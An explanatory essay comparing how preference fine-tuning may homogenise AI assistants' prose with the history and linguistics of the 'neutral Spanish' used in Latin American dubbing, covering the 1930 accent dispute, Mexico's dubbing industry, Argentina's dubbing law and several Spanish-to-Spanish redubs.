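# Preference fine-tuning and neutral Spanish: two ways of producing a language without a place

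## What do "register", "neutral Spanish" and "preference fine-tuning" mean?

Neutral Spanish (*español neutro*) is the Spanish that studios use to dub a film once for all of Latin America. Translators and voice actors avoid words, sounds and turns of phrase that would place a character in Buenos Aires or Havana, so that one recording can serve nearly twenty countries. Preference fine-tuning is a stage in building AI chat assistants. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. They collect judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones.

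A studio and an AI company do very different work, but their products invite comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that models given this kind of training produce less varied answers than the models they came from. To many users, assistants also seem to share one polished voice that comes from no particular place. That impression may or may not be accurate, and measuring it requires some vocabulary from linguistics and machine learning.

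### Varieties, registers and marked forms

People who share a region, class or ethnic background tend to speak alike, and linguists call their shared form of a language a variety or dialect, such as Mexican Spanish or African American English. A register is tied to an occasion instead of a group. A judge in Lima uses one register to write a ruling and another to tease her brother, though her background stays the same. *Register, Genre, and Style*, a standard textbook by Biber and Conrad, uses "variety" for both dialects and registers, but using it only for dialects is more helpful when discussing how the two relate.

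Biber and Conrad's example of a register is friends talking on the way to a restaurant. The friends often say "I" and "you" and ask questions because the other person is there to answer. These features are rare in news reports because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and normally leaves her own feelings out. Biber and Conrad conclude that a register's features follow from its situation. An AI assistant answers strangers in writing about any subject, so some of the sameness in its prose could be functional. Biber and Conrad also conclude that registers differ in how often each feature occurs. News reports contain pronouns, for example, but fewer than conversation does. A single sentence therefore seldom identifies a register, and a researcher has to count features over many texts.

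A marked form is a word, sound or construction that suggests something about the speaker's region, class or situation. "Y'all" suggests the American South, and "heretofore" suggests a lawyer. "Wee" suggests Scotland or Ulster, while its unmarked equivalent, "small", suggests little about the speaker. Markedness depends on the listener. "Fortnight" sounds British to an American but ordinary to a Briton.

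Standard languages complicate this picture. Milroy (2001), in *Language ideologies and the consequences of standardization*, defines standardisation as imposing uniformity on a class of objects. For a language, the standard is in practice the form that schools teach, that courts and publishers use, and that most people regard as correct. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, names English, French and Spanish among the languages whose speakers live in "standard language cultures", where the belief that a standard exists shapes how people think about language in general. A standard usually starts as one group's variety, commonly the formal speech of the educated upper class, and then becomes everybody's register for formal occasions. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a text is formal or merely standard.

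### A language with several standards

Spanish has no single centre. López González (2019), in *Español neutro — español latino*, reports that of the roughly 477 million native speakers the Instituto Cervantes counted in 2017, a quarter lived in Mexico and only about 9% in Spain. He describes multiple standards, each based on the prestige of a country's capital and main cities. The language academies, once led from Madrid, now accept this. The *Presentación institucional* of ASALE, the association that unites them, describes a shared polycentric norm that recognises the varieties of each region.

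The differences show up in the pronouns people use to address each other, which Calderón Campos (2010) maps in *Formas de tratamiento*. To address a friend, speakers in most of Mexico, Peru and the Caribbean use *tú*. Those in Argentina, Paraguay, Costa Rica and Nicaragua use *vos*, which has its own verb endings. Chile, Uruguay, Guatemala and several other countries have both, and the choice can depend on age, education and sex. To address a group of friends, speakers in most of Spain use *vosotros*, but the Americas and nearly all of the Canary Islands have replaced it with *ustedes*.

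| | "You have", to one friend | "You have", to several friends |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | *tú tienes* | *vosotros tenéis* |
| Mexico City | *tú tienes* | *ustedes tienen* |
| Buenos Aires | *vos tenés* | *ustedes tienen* |
| Santiago de Chile, young and informal | *tú tenís* | *ustedes tienen* |

Pronunciation varies along different regional lines. In Madrid, the *z* in *caza* ("hunt") sounds like the *th* in English "think", while *casa* ("house") has an *s*. Throughout the Americas the two words sound the same. López González notes that, from the perspective of the Americas, the Madrid sound is a marked Castilian feature. Vocabulary varies less regularly. A drinking straw is a *popote* in Mexico and a *pajita* in Spain; a waiter is a *mesero* in much of the Americas and a *camarero* in Spain; a tyre may be a *llanta*, a *goma*, a *cubierta* or a *caucho*, depending on the region.

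Neutral Spanish is the industry's response to these regional differences. It has the American *s*, uses *tú* and *usted* but not *vosotros*, and replaces local words with ones that more countries share, such as *neumático* for "tyre". Viewers know it best from dubbed films, series and cartoons, where it is often labelled "Latin Spanish". López González also finds it in news on CNN en Español, football commentary on ESPN, advertising, video games, call centres, and the synthetic voices of phones and museum guides. Some American producers of telenovelas (Latin American serial melodramas) employ a "neutral accent director" to make actors from different countries sound alike.

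Crego García (2025), in *¿Qué es el español neutro?*, argues that neutral Spanish is a register, close to a professional jargon, that professionals designed for use in particular situations. It never had a community of native speakers, so its features come from the decisions of people in the trade, whose knowledge of the language varies. Still, she writes, its territorial base is Mexican and its social base is the prestigious speech of the Mexican capital. Neutral Spanish is therefore a register defined by its use, but it keeps a good deal of one variety in its sound. An assistant's prose has no native speakers either, and one can reasonably ask whether it too is based on the language of a particular place and group.

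### How developers make a chat assistant

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A page that opens in Argentine slang will probably go on in Argentine slang, and a question may be followed by more questions, as on an exam paper. The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of the model after each later stage of training, so those stages can be examined. According to Karouzos and colleagues, its base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in the main phase of pretraining.

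Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The general-purpose assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct, learned from about 2.2 million examples, many of them written by OpenAI's GPT models rather than by people. The new model is likely to pick up whatever style those examples share.

Preference tuning comes next, and there are two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the judges will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on about 260,000 pairs.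 A GPT model acted as the judge for part of that data, so the preferences used in tuning may come from paid annotators or from another model.

Suppose a driver in Córdoba, Argentina, writes that a tyre has burst on the motorway and asks what to do. The model drafts two answers with the same advice. One begins *Tranquilo, poné las balizas* ("Easy now, put your hazards on"), with the Argentine verb form and the Argentine word for the lights. The other begins *Mantenga la calma y encienda las luces de emergencia*, which could come from a manual printed in any Spanish-speaking country. An annotator picks the second, and the dataset gains a row containing the driver's message, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The annotator may live in Bogotá and not have recognised *balizas*, or may have found the first answer too chummy for an emergency, or may have preferred the second answer's layout,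 but the row doesn't record the reason. Training on it makes the second answer more likely relative to the first, and can also make the model favour any other features that distinguish the second answer, including ones the annotator wasn't judging.

Many assistants are then trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and a program checks the final number or runs the code against tests. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts for this stage. Unlike in RLHF, the reward comes from the check and not from people's preferences between phrasings. If a model's language became more uniform at this stage, human taste could not be the direct cause.

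### What "neutral" can mean

The word "neutral" covers at least three different claims, and a 1988 Argentine government decree on dubbing combines two of them in one sentence. The decree, which López González quotes, defines neutral Spanish as "pure" speech that the whole Spanish-speaking public knows and accepts, free of regional idioms. He complains that "pure" is too vague to guide anybody. The rest of the definition contains one claim about what speakers share and another about what the language leaves out.

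Neutral can mean common to all speakers. The linguist María Antonieta Andión Herrero, on whom both López González and Crego García rely, requires this of every element in a standard language. But she counts passive command as enough, so a form qualifies if people understand it, even if they would never use it. *Tú tienes* therefore qualifies in Buenos Aires.

Neutral can also mean free of marked forms, and *tú tienes* is not very neutral in that sense. Calderón Campos reports that Argentines regard *tú* as foreign to their community, and that young middle- and upper-class Chileans find the textbook verb form cold, bookish and imposed by school. A form can be understood everywhere and still sound foreign or bookish. Since markedness varies with the listener, someone has to decide which listeners to go by. The Mexican linguist Raúl Ávila proposes going by population and choosing the word that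 is most common across the Spanish-speaking countries. This rule is clear, but it favors large countries such as Mexico, which has about a quarter of the speakers.

The third sense of "neutral", favouring nobody, is the hardest to satisfy, and people tend to assume it once the first two are in place. The linguistic anthropologist Kathryn Woolard calls this assumption anonymity. Woolard (2005), in *Language and Identity Choice in Catalonia*, contrasts it with authenticity as a ground on which a language can claim authority. Authenticity gives a way of speaking value because it comes from somewhere in particular, while anonymity gives it value because it seems to come from nowhere and so to be open to everyone. Dominant languages usually claim anonymity. Woolard (2017), in *Kit Woolard on her new book, Singular and Plural*, adds that people come to hear such languages as a "voice from nowhere".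 She thinks this ideology is misleading, because a standard belongs to some people more than to others, and those at the margins notice first. Her example is young Black Americans who reject the supposedly unmarked English of the school as "too white".

The linguist José Luis Ramírez Luengo raises a similar objection to neutral Spanish. According to Crego García, he argues that no accent is neutral, that nobody has produced objective criteria for calling one variety neutral, and that neutral Spanish is on the same level as other varieties. She agrees that the name is bad but defends neutral Spanish as a practical tool. Both positions seem tenable, because he objects to the third sense and her defence relies on little more than the first. An actor from Mexico City has less to unlearn for a neutral dub than an actor from Buenos Aires, no matter how well audiences in both cities understand the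 result.

A language model's answer can likewise be neutral in one sense but not in another. An answer that every user can read may still contain forms associated with a particular place. Even without such forms, it may suit some users' habits much better than others'. The question "Does preference tuning produce a neutral register?" is therefore too vague to test, but researchers can test it as three separate questions.

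1. Does the diversity of a model's answers fall during post-training? To find out, researchers put the same prompt to the model many times, before and after each stage, and measure how far the answers differ. Karouzos and colleagues draw sixteen answers per prompt and score wording and meaning separately, since a model can rephrase one idea sixteen times.

2. Does what remains look like a standard register? A fall in diversity does not settle this. A model that gave every user the same reply in broad Glaswegian would have lost almost all its diversity and would be nobody's idea of neutral. The evidence has to come from counts of marked forms and of register features, and it has to separate the model's default, meaning what it produces when the prompt does not ask for any style, from what it can still do on request.

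3. Is preference tuning the cause? The pretraining text, the SFT examples and the reinforcement learning on checkable answers are all plausible culprits. Comparing a model just before and just after the preference stage helps, though an earlier stage may already have done most of the narrowing. Olmo 3 offers a second comparison: one branch of the family, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT and no DPO in between.

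## How did dubbing come to have a neutral Spanish, and what happened when studios tried several?

Silent films were cheap to export because distributors only had to translate the title cards. Once actors spoke, Hollywood had to choose which Spanish to use. Over the next eighty years, studios went from a mix of accents to a single version, then two, then four, then back to two. Few of these choices followed a plan, and nobody has published the reasons for some of them.

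### The war of the accents

Hollywood's first Spanish-language feature, *Sombras habaneras* (1929), failed badly. The UCLA Film & Television Archive blames low production values and a clash of Spanish accents, and reports that *La rosa de fuego* and *Alma de gaucho* did as badly a year later. Independent producers had made all three. The big studios then began shooting their own films once per language, with a different cast each time. Universal's Spanish *Dracula* (1931) cast a Spanish actor as the count and a Mexican actress as the heroine. Mexican critics in Los Angeles were unimpressed by such films. The archive quotes one, Rafael Saavedra, who found in them "an absolute ignorance of our customs, our clothing, and our lexicon".

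A quarrel followed, which historians call the "war of the accents". Much of it was about *c*, *z* and *ll*, which Castilians and most Spanish Americans pronounced differently. *Una temprana polémica sobre el policentrismo de la lengua española (1929-1931)* (Zamora Salamanca, 2022) follows the dispute through the newspapers and film magazines of the time. On 18 January 1930 the American producers' association agreed with the Del Amo Foundation, represented by the Marquis of Villa-Alcázar, that films would use the language of the Spanish stage unless the story took place in a country with a distinctive accent. Characters from such a country would speak as people there did. The agreement made Castilian the default and treated every other accent as a marker of where a character came from.

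A month later the Mexican writer José Vasconcelos and a group of professors and journalists published a protest, backed by six Latin American consuls in Los Angeles. They wrote that Spanish Americans heard the Castilian consonants as "an intolerable affectation", and that a foreigner who used them would get a laugh. They asked for clear, correct Spanish rather than a Mexican or Colombian accent, and attached no great importance to three consonants and a slight difference of intonation. In May an association led by several of the same people argued that offending Spanish American ears was bad business, because some 85 million Spanish speakers lived south of the Rio Grande and would probably take about 90% of the films.

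The phonetician Tomás Navarro Tomás replied from Madrid. He did not want to make Latin Americans pronounce the *z* at home, but he thought that actors should, as he said Mexican theatre companies already did. He also considered a standard Latin American pronunciation made from several regional accents, and predicted that audiences everywhere would reject it as capricious and strange. He was right about the mixtures, but he did not foresee that one region's accent might work with its most local features removed.

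Spain's consul in San Francisco, Sebastián de Romero, then invited his Latin American colleagues to his home, where they met on 6 December 1930. Pato (2011), in *La langue espagnole et le cinéma parlant*, reproduces their statement, which carries that date. Scholars often date the meeting to 1931, probably because a Madrid journal printed the statement in January of that year. Marín Hernández (2024), in *El doblaje interlectal*, is one of them, and agrees with the translation scholar Adrián Fuentes-Luque that the meeting was "the first formal attempt" to regulate neutral Spanish for audiovisual translation.

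Sixteen consuls signed, including Haiti's, but Mexico's stayed away. The signatories declared that educated Latin Americans spoke as correctly as educated Spaniards, but recommended that all Spanish-speaking countries adapt their pronunciation to Spain's norm. They also recommended that films exclude regional accents, except to characterise people from those regions. This may have been the first attempt to regulate a neutral Spanish, but it favoured the accent of Spain, which later neutral Spanish excluded.

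The statement is also weak evidence of what Latin Americans wanted to hear. Its signers included consuls from seven countries whose consuls in Los Angeles had backed the opposite position in February. The Mexican writer Victoriano Salado Álvarez ridiculed the signers and praised Mexico's consul for not attending, which he thought had defended the country's industry and trade.

Two men who wrote about the studios proposed something closer to the later practice. In September 1930 the journalist Miguel de Zárraga, in an article on Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer's Spanish films, called for a "neutral" Spanish with no specific accent and no local idioms. In 1931 Josep Carner Ribalta, a Catalan who adapted dialogue for Paramount, wrote that the adapter should use what he called standard Spanish and avoid every "españolismo", "mexicanismo" and "cubanismo", without sounding academic or theatrical. The consuls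 had chosen one accent over the others, whereas Carner Ribalta proposed removing regionally marked forms, including those of Spain.

Neither approach had much time to become established. According to Pato, the economic crisis ended Hollywood's contracts with its Spanish-speaking artists, and the studios stopped making multiple versions in 1932.

### How Mexico became the home of dubbing

Dubbing let a studio keep its film and replace only the voices. Disney recorded its first Spanish dubs in the United States, where dubbing was not yet an established profession and the available Spanish speakers came from many countries. The best-known failure is *Pinocchio* (1940). According to *El español neutro en el doblaje latino* (Martínez Moreno, 2022), its Spanish dub mixed Argentine, Mexican, Cuban, North American and Spanish accents so haphazardly that the public rejected it.

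The details of this story are less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Mazzitelli and Garrido Domené (2019), in *Las variedades del español a través del doblaje cinematográfico*, tell much the same story about *Snow White*, Disney's first feature. Martínez Moreno also lists *Pinocchio* among the films that Argentine studios dubbed, which is hard to reconcile with a cast from five places. Some films had more than one dub, so the accounts may be compatible. In each account, early dubs with mixed accents were poorly received, and Disney responded by looking for a uniform cast.

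Several places competed to supply a neutral Spanish. Martínez Moreno explains that the Second World War cut Hollywood off from much of its European market, which made Latin America more important. Studios in Los Angeles and Miami could not find enough actors from any one country, and bringing them in was expensive. Puerto Rico had tax advantages and was close to the United States, but its dubbing industry suffered in the 1970s, when a campaign for statehood brought pressure to use English. Argentina had experienced film-makers, but Latin American audiences reportedly never quite liked the accent.

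Mexico had the region's largest film industry in the 1940s and 1950s, with sound stages that companies could convert for dubbing and technicians who knew how to record dialogue. It was also the region's biggest film market, and it stayed fairly stable for decades while coups and economic crises disrupted its competitors. Martínez Moreno concludes that neutral Spanish became Mexican through Mexico's power over the market, though it did not start out that way. Most of his explanation fits the known facts, but the part about Argentina is conjecture, since he found no detailed history of dubbing there.

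Disney moved its Spanish dubbing to Mexico around 1950. The Churubusco studio dubbed *Cinderella* for the whole Spanish-speaking world, according to García Aguiar's *A vueltas con el español neutro* (2025). Edmundo Santos directed the dub, translated and adapted the script, and wrote the Spanish lyrics. He was also responsible for *Alice in Wonderland*, *Peter Pan*, *Lady and the Tramp*, *The Jungle Book* and *The Aristocats*, so for a generation of children, much of what counted as neutral was what sounded neutral to Santos. Elsewhere in the trade, bilingual actors and directors often did the translating without training in it, and they also relied on their own sense of what people would understand.

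Scholars disagree about when this became "neutral Spanish". In the more common account, the variety developed gradually between the 1930s and the 1950s, as distributors and dubbing crews learned to avoid local words. Martínez Moreno contrasts this with López González's claim that several film producers in Guadalajara agreed on it in the mid-1960s. The gradual account looks stronger, because Zárraga was already asking for a neutral Spanish in 1930 and Santos was dubbing for the entire Spanish-speaking market by 1950. A later agreement in Guadalajara could have codified the practice, but it could hardly have created it.

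There is also some doubt about the motive. Most accounts treat neutral Spanish as a way to save money, since one dub costs less than several, but Marín Hernández calls its commercial origins "supposed" and notes that some authors, including Fuentes-Luque, question them. The quarrel of 1930 gives these doubts some support, because the producers' association accepted the Castilian stage norm even though, by the protesters' figures, nine-tenths of the market was in the Americas. Prestige seems to have mattered more than sales at that point, and the commercial and linguistic choices coincided only later.

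### Argentina makes neutrality a legal requirement

Argentina is unusual in having written neutral Spanish into law, which its Congress did in May 1986 with law 23.316. According to INCAA's *Resolución 3126/2014* (2014), a ruling by the national film institute, the law requires dubbing for television to be in "neutral Castilian" that the whole public of Spanish-speaking America can understand, so performers must avoid sounding too Argentine. The law covers films, series, advertising and trailers, and it specifies who may do the work, including actors who have graduated from a particular dubbing seminar.

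Decree 1091/88 supplied the definition two years later. López González found its call for "pure" speech too vague, and Martínez Moreno likewise objects that it does not specify how anyone could achieve such neutrality. The decree is also stricter than the law, which requires only Spanish that people in the Americas can understand, because it requires Spanish that people everywhere, including in Spain, know and accept.

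Listeners on both sides of the Atlantic understand *caza* whether it is pronounced with an *s* or with the Castilian "th" sound. But Vasconcelos and his co-signatories found the Castilian sound affected, and audiences in Spain would later want it back in their films. Read literally, the decree may rule out both pronunciations, and with them any dub that contains a *z*. In practice, the dubbing trade decides whose acceptance matters, and it has no agreed definition of neutral Spanish either. When the linguist Raúl Ávila interviewed dubbing professionals, they told him only that they avoided localisms, and one said he looked words up in the Academy's dictionary and on the internet.

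For a long time the difficulty had few consequences. The law firm Sheppard Mullin writes in *Film distributors will face new administrative hurdles in Argentina* that the law existed only on paper until President Cristina Kirchner issued decree 933/2013, twenty-seven years after its passage. This overlooks the 1988 decree that regulated the law, but it is probably right about enforcement. The delay also explains why some scholars speak of a dubbing law "of 2013". Staudinger and Kailuweit do so in *Norma(s) pluricéntrica(s) y medios de comunicación*, their study of "argentino neutro", a supposed variety that they associate with the law.

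The film institute then issued a series of rules. INCAA's *Resolución 1650/2022* (2022) cites earlier ones from 2013, 2015 and September 2022. The institute was still administering the law in 2024, when INCAA's *Instructivo certificado de libre deuda para estudios/laboratorios de doblaje* (2024) set out how a dubbing studio could obtain the certificate it needs to operate. The certificate shows that a studio has no outstanding debts, but not that its actors sound neutral. It is unclear whether anyone has enforced the language requirement since then.

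### From one version to two

Spain also received films and series dubbed into neutral Spanish. Llorente Pinto recalls that they arrived from Mexican and Puerto Rican studios in the 1960s, with an unfamiliar accent and some odd expressions. Sources at Spain's public broadcaster said that it stopped using these dubs in 1973, although some cartoons and Brazilian telenovelas were still dubbed this way for decades. Llorente Pinto adds that Spanish viewers also disliked the poor lip synchronisation, so language was not the only reason for their resistance.

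Disney made a single dub for all Spanish speakers until *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990). With *Beauty and the Beast* (1991) it began making a separate one for Spain, a practice that became so common in the industry that scholars now call it the "Beauty and the Beast strategy". Llorente Pinto attributes the change to Spanish audiences, who wanted a different pronunciation. The linguist Francisco Moreno Fernández suggests that the split lasted because Spaniards are used to thinking of themselves as a separate case, Mexicans have little reason to object when their capital's speech becomes the "Latin American" model, and other Latin Americans have come to expect that speech in films.

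Disney then redubbed some of its older films, with mixed results. *The Little Mermaid* had opened in Spain in 1990 with the single dub, and in 1998 Disney gave it a new one in the Spanish of Spain. Although the audience there had wanted its own version, Mazzitelli and Garrido Domené report that viewers heard the new dub as a clumsy imitation of the film they knew. According to García Aguiar, the criticism was strong enough that Disney put the original dub back on the DVD.

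The people who rejected the new *Little Mermaid* shared an accent with its characters but had grown up with the other voices, which suggests that audience preference is not a fixed fact about accents. Marín Hernández argues more generally that what viewers accept in a dub depends mainly on what they are used to watching, and much less on the features of the variety itself. If so, the demand for neutral Spanish that a studio points to is partly a result of its own earlier dubs.

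Some films were redubbed for reasons other than language. Evangelina Elizondo, the voice of Cinderella, sued Disney over royalties about forty years after recording the part. Lupita Pérez Arias, who had sung for Snow White and Sleeping Beauty, also went to court. Disney replaced the old recordings in 1997 and 2001. *Cinderella* and *Snow White* each got one new dub for Spain and another for Latin America, while *Sleeping Beauty* got only one.

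García Aguiar compared the scripts and found that parts of the old translation had survived. Santos's 1964 *Snow White* had the queen address a "slave of the mirror", dropping the English word "magic", and both 2001 dubs did the same, including the one for Spain. The new translators evidently kept some lines because audiences knew them, so choices Santos had made for a single market remained in use after studios began making separate dubs.

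### The four-version experiment

Between *The Incredibles* (2004) and *WALL-E* (2008), Disney and its animation partner Pixar released films in four Spanish dubs, which Disney labelled neutral, Mexican, Argentine and Castilian. Linguists often describe neutral Spanish as Mexican Spanish with the local features taken out, but Disney evidently thought the two differed enough to justify a second recording. Argentines could now hear a Hollywood cartoon in something like their own speech.

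Disney ended the experiment after *WALL-E* and returned to one dub for Spain and one for Latin America. Mazzitelli and Garrido Domené quote a 2009 study by Luis Alberto Iglesias Gómez that still described a new tendency to abandon neutral Spanish as the only option for Latin America and to offer dubs with each country's accents and humour.

The reason Disney went back to its usual strategy is not documented. Martínez Moreno writes only that attempts to widen the range did not prosper, and Marín Hernández, who cites him, reports the return without explaining it. Neither offers a statement from the company. Cost is the natural explanation, since Disney had long kept to a single dub to save on recordings, but this is an inference. Audiences may also have shown little interest in the local versions, or cinemas and broadcasters may have found four versions awkward to handle.

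The end of the policy does not by itself show that viewers preferred one neutral voice. If Argentine children preferred the Argentine *Incredibles* and Disney dropped such dubs anyway, the return to neutral Spanish was a budget decision. If they didn't care, neutral Spanish had already become the normal sound of a cartoon, and the local version addressed a problem that few viewers had. Deciding between these explanations would require the cost of each dub and the ticket sales for each version in places where both were showing.

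### Redubbing Spanish into Spanish

Films redubbed from one variety of Spanish into another show most clearly what a dub can remove. Marín Hernández has collected examples going back to the 1960s. Graciela Borges won the best actress award at San Sebastián for the Argentine film *Crónica de una señora* (1971), and Spanish distributors then replaced her voice with another woman's. Mexican actors revoiced *Donkey Xote* (2007), a Spanish cartoon based on *Don Quixote*, for Latin America. Distributors have even redubbed Argentine films and series for the rest of the region. Redubs for Latin America generally use neutral Spanish, while those for Spain use the standard of Spain. Both remove the forms that mark a film as coming from somewhere else.

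The Mexican horror film *Km 31* (2007) suffered more than most, because its plot depends on the difference between two accents. It begins with a colonial legend in which a Spanish soldier seduces a Mexican woman. When she discovers that he only wants her to bear him children, she drowns herself and her son. Their ghosts haunt the present, where the old conflict continues in a milder form between Nuño, a Spaniard, and Omar, a Mexican. Nuño is jealous of Omar, and the two men insult each other's origins. In the original, Nuño is the only main character who has an accent from Spain.

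The co-producer Filmax had all the characters redubbed in the Spanish of Spain. Once they all sounded like Nuño, nobody could plausibly call him a foreigner, so the adapters had to rewrite the dialogue. The examples below come from Marín Hernández's comparison of the two versions.

| Mexican original | Dub for Spain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Pinche español nerviosito* ("Jumpy bloody Spaniard") | *El niño pijo está nerviosito* ("The posh kid is jumpy") | An insult about nationality becomes one about class |
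| *Entiendo tu idioma* ("I understand your language") | *Ya te he entendido* ("I've understood you") | Nuño's sneer at Mexican speech disappears |
| *¿Boli? Eh... ¿pluma?* ("Pen?" in Spain's word, then in Mexico's) | *¿Tiene... un boli?* ("Have you got... a pen?") | A foreigner correcting himself becomes a man who hesitates |
| *Yo escuché a esa mujer en Río Mixcoac* ("I heard that woman on Río Mixcoac") | *Yo escuché a esa mujer en el río* ("I heard that woman at the river") | An avenue in Mexico City becomes an unnamed river |

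No single change looks drastic, and a Spanish viewer could follow the film without noticing any of them. Together they remove the modern half of the parallel the story depends on, leaving two men who quarrel for personal reasons. The images are still Mexican, with posters in the police station that call for a better Mexico and a door marked with the Mexican word for "pull". A police radio in the background also keeps its original accent.

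The task was only to exchange one national variety of Spanish for another, but some changes had nothing to do with region and made the script less conversational. One character's clipped, casual promise to let someone know if anything comes up becomes a complete conditional sentence in the dub. A police inspector who addresses Nuño as *tú* switches to the formal *usted*. Marín Hernández connects the fuller sentences with a general tendency of translated dialogue to become more standard than its source.

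The director, Rigoberto Castañeda, called the redub "an absolute absurdity", and Adrià Collado, the Spanish actor who played Nuño, sided with him. The Mexican producer, Billy Rovzar, supported Filmax. He told the press that the film would open in Spain with 200 copies if it was dubbed and 40 if it wasn't. That is a strong commercial argument, but those figures were the distributor's offer and don't show that Spanish audiences would have stayed away from the original, since Filmax never let them choose between the two versions.

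*Metegol* (2013), an animated film by the Argentine director Juan José Campanella, lost its Argentine setting when it was adapted for Spain. It became *Futbolín*, the local name for table football, and Spanish actors replaced the Argentine voices. *La traducción interdialectal como práctica domesticadora* (Marín Hernández, 2022) describes changes that go well beyond pronouns and slang. The Copa Libertadores, South America's main club competition, became the Champions League, and an Argentine *intendente* became a Spanish *alcalde* (mayor). Marín Hernández concludes that the distributors wanted to present the film as one made by Spaniards for Spaniards. Disney did the opposite with *Coco*. It kept the Mexican accents in Spain because the film was full of Mexican culture, and it evidently expected Spanish audiences to accept accents it regarded as part of the product.

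In 2018 Netflix released *Élite*, a Spanish thriller about teenagers at an exclusive school, in Latin America with an additional soundtrack in "Latin" Spanish. Arroyo Hernández and Chacón García, in *Élite es la leche en versión latina* (2026), transcribed both soundtracks of one episode and aligned them line by line. They counted 93 altered items of vocabulary in just under 48 minutes, which they consider few. Some were regional replacements, such as *celular* for *móvil* ("mobile phone"). But the dubbers also removed or replaced *pues* ("well", "then") in 16 of its 19 occurrences, although the Academy's dictionary does not mark it as regional. They toned down the swearing too, for example by changing *cabrón* ("bastard") to *colega* ("mate").

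Some of these choices are hard to justify by geography. Arroyo Hernández and Chacón García point out that no dictionary of words peculiar to Spain exists, so the dubbers had to rely on their own impression of what sounded Spanish. They seem to have removed some expressions that Latin Americans would have understood, making the teenagers sound less lively. Neither Netflix nor the dubbing studios have explained their criteria, or why a series in Spanish needed a Spanish dub. Netflix did keep the original soundtrack, including the swearing, alongside the new one, so viewers could switch back to it. Cinema audiences for the Spanish version of *Km 31* did not have that option.

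## What does neutral Spanish keep, and what does it take out?

The dubbers of *Élite* replaced some of the words they found too specific to Spain and cut others. *Élite es la leche en versión latina* shows that they replaced *gilipollas* ("dickhead") with *imbécil*, an insult that works in any Spanish-speaking country, but cut *macho* ("man", "mate"). The linguist Miguel Gutiérrez Maté, in *El llamado español latino de los doblajes cinematográficos* (2017), treats finding a shared word and removing a regionally marked one as separate operations. This distinction explains much of what neutral Spanish keeps and loses.

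### Two filters on a Mexican base

Gutiérrez Maté calls the language of Latin American dubs an "exportable" Mexican Spanish. Most of the actors are Mexican, whether they record in Mexico or Los Angeles, and two filters adapt their Spanish for other countries. One selects forms that the standard varieties of the Americas share, and the other removes marked forms of every kind, not just regional ones. He finds both in the guidelines of a Mexican dubbing company, which call for expressions common to Latin America and an accent that doesn't identify a region.

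A form counts as shared only if it is both standard and widespread. *Haiga*, a variant of the verb form *haya*, is used in many countries but stigmatized in all of them, so it doesn't count.

The two filters differ in what the audience loses. When dubbers find a shared word, the audience gets the same information in a more familiar form. When they remove a marked word and find no equivalent, the audience loses what it could have learned about the speaker from that word. Gutiérrez Maté would reserve the term "neutral" for the results of this removal, though the dubbing trade uses it for the whole variety. Anyone looking for neutralisation in other texts, including a language model's answers, should count the two effects separately, because a text can use words that everyone knows and still be full of swearing.

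Forms that are standard in Mexico can pass through both filters. In the dub of *Cloud Atlas*, the 2012 film that Gutiérrez Maté uses as his case study, "You won't pull that trigger" becomes *No jalarás ese gatillo*. He searched a corpus of modern Spanish and found *jalar* with *gatillo* ("trigger") seven times in the Mexican press, against nine for the alternative *apretar*. He found only three examples of *jalar* with *gatillo* from the rest of the Americas. The dub also has *Entre más muertes, mejor* ("The more deaths, the better"). The academies' usage guide accepts this construction as educated only in Mexico and Central America, although Gutiérrez Maté also found it in Colombian writing.

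### From consonants to insults

Pronunciation is the most settled part of neutral Spanish. Besides using the American *s*, actors pronounce *ll* and *y* alike, and softly, without the buzzing sound of Buenos Aires. They keep the *s* at the end of a syllable, which speakers in Havana, Caracas and Santiago often weaken to an *h*. Llorente Pinto, in *El español neutro existe*, compares these firm consonants to the speech of the American highlands. López González matches them to the speech of Mexico City and Bogotá, so a listener could not tell from the consonants alone where a dub comes from.

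Neutral Spanish may keep Mexican intonation. Gutiérrez Maté hears its Mexican base most clearly there, and Marín Hernández agrees that neutral dubs basically reproduce the Mexican pattern. He quotes Pedro Henríquez Ureña's 1938 description of how statements end. In Madrid the pitch falls steadily, while in popular Mexican speech it rises by about a musical third to the second-to-last syllable, which is long, and then drops by about a sixth to a very short last one.

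Llorente Pinto disagrees and hears no particular intonation in neutral Spanish. She says Spanish viewers found this the oddest thing about it. But nobody can speak without intonation, so the viewers presumably noticed an unfamiliar one. She and Gutiérrez Maté both judged the intonation by ear, and Henríquez Ureña was describing popular speech, not the educated Mexican speech used in the studios. The actors may well use a milder version of the pattern.

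The grammar of neutral Spanish broadly follows Latin American usage. In *Cloud Atlas*, the dub for Spain has *me he enamorado* ("I have fallen in love"), while the Latin American dub uses the simple past, *me enamoré*. "I love him" is *lo amo* instead of Spain's *le quiero*, which uses a different pronoun and verb.

Usage varies within that outline. Llorente Pinto studied *Terranostra*, a Brazilian telenovela that a Mexican company dubbed and Spanish television began showing in 2001. Its characters switch between the simple and compound past in similar contexts, and a maid is called both *criada* and *mucama*. According to Martínez Moreno, Montilla Martos reports some uses of *le* for *lo*, but Gutiérrez Maté found none in *Cloud Atlas*.

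The Latin American dub of *Cloud Atlas* expresses more than the one made in Spain in one respect. A doctor called Goose addresses the young lawyer Ewing as *usted*, the formal "you". When Ewing nearly faints in the heat, Goose grabs him and says *Debemos llevarte a la sombra* ("We must get you into the shade"), using the familiar *te*. In their next scene he goes back to *usted*. Gutiérrez Maté says that speakers in Spain can no longer switch like this, and the dub made there keeps *usted* throughout. English has only "you", so the Mexican dubbers added the fatherly warmth that the switch conveys.

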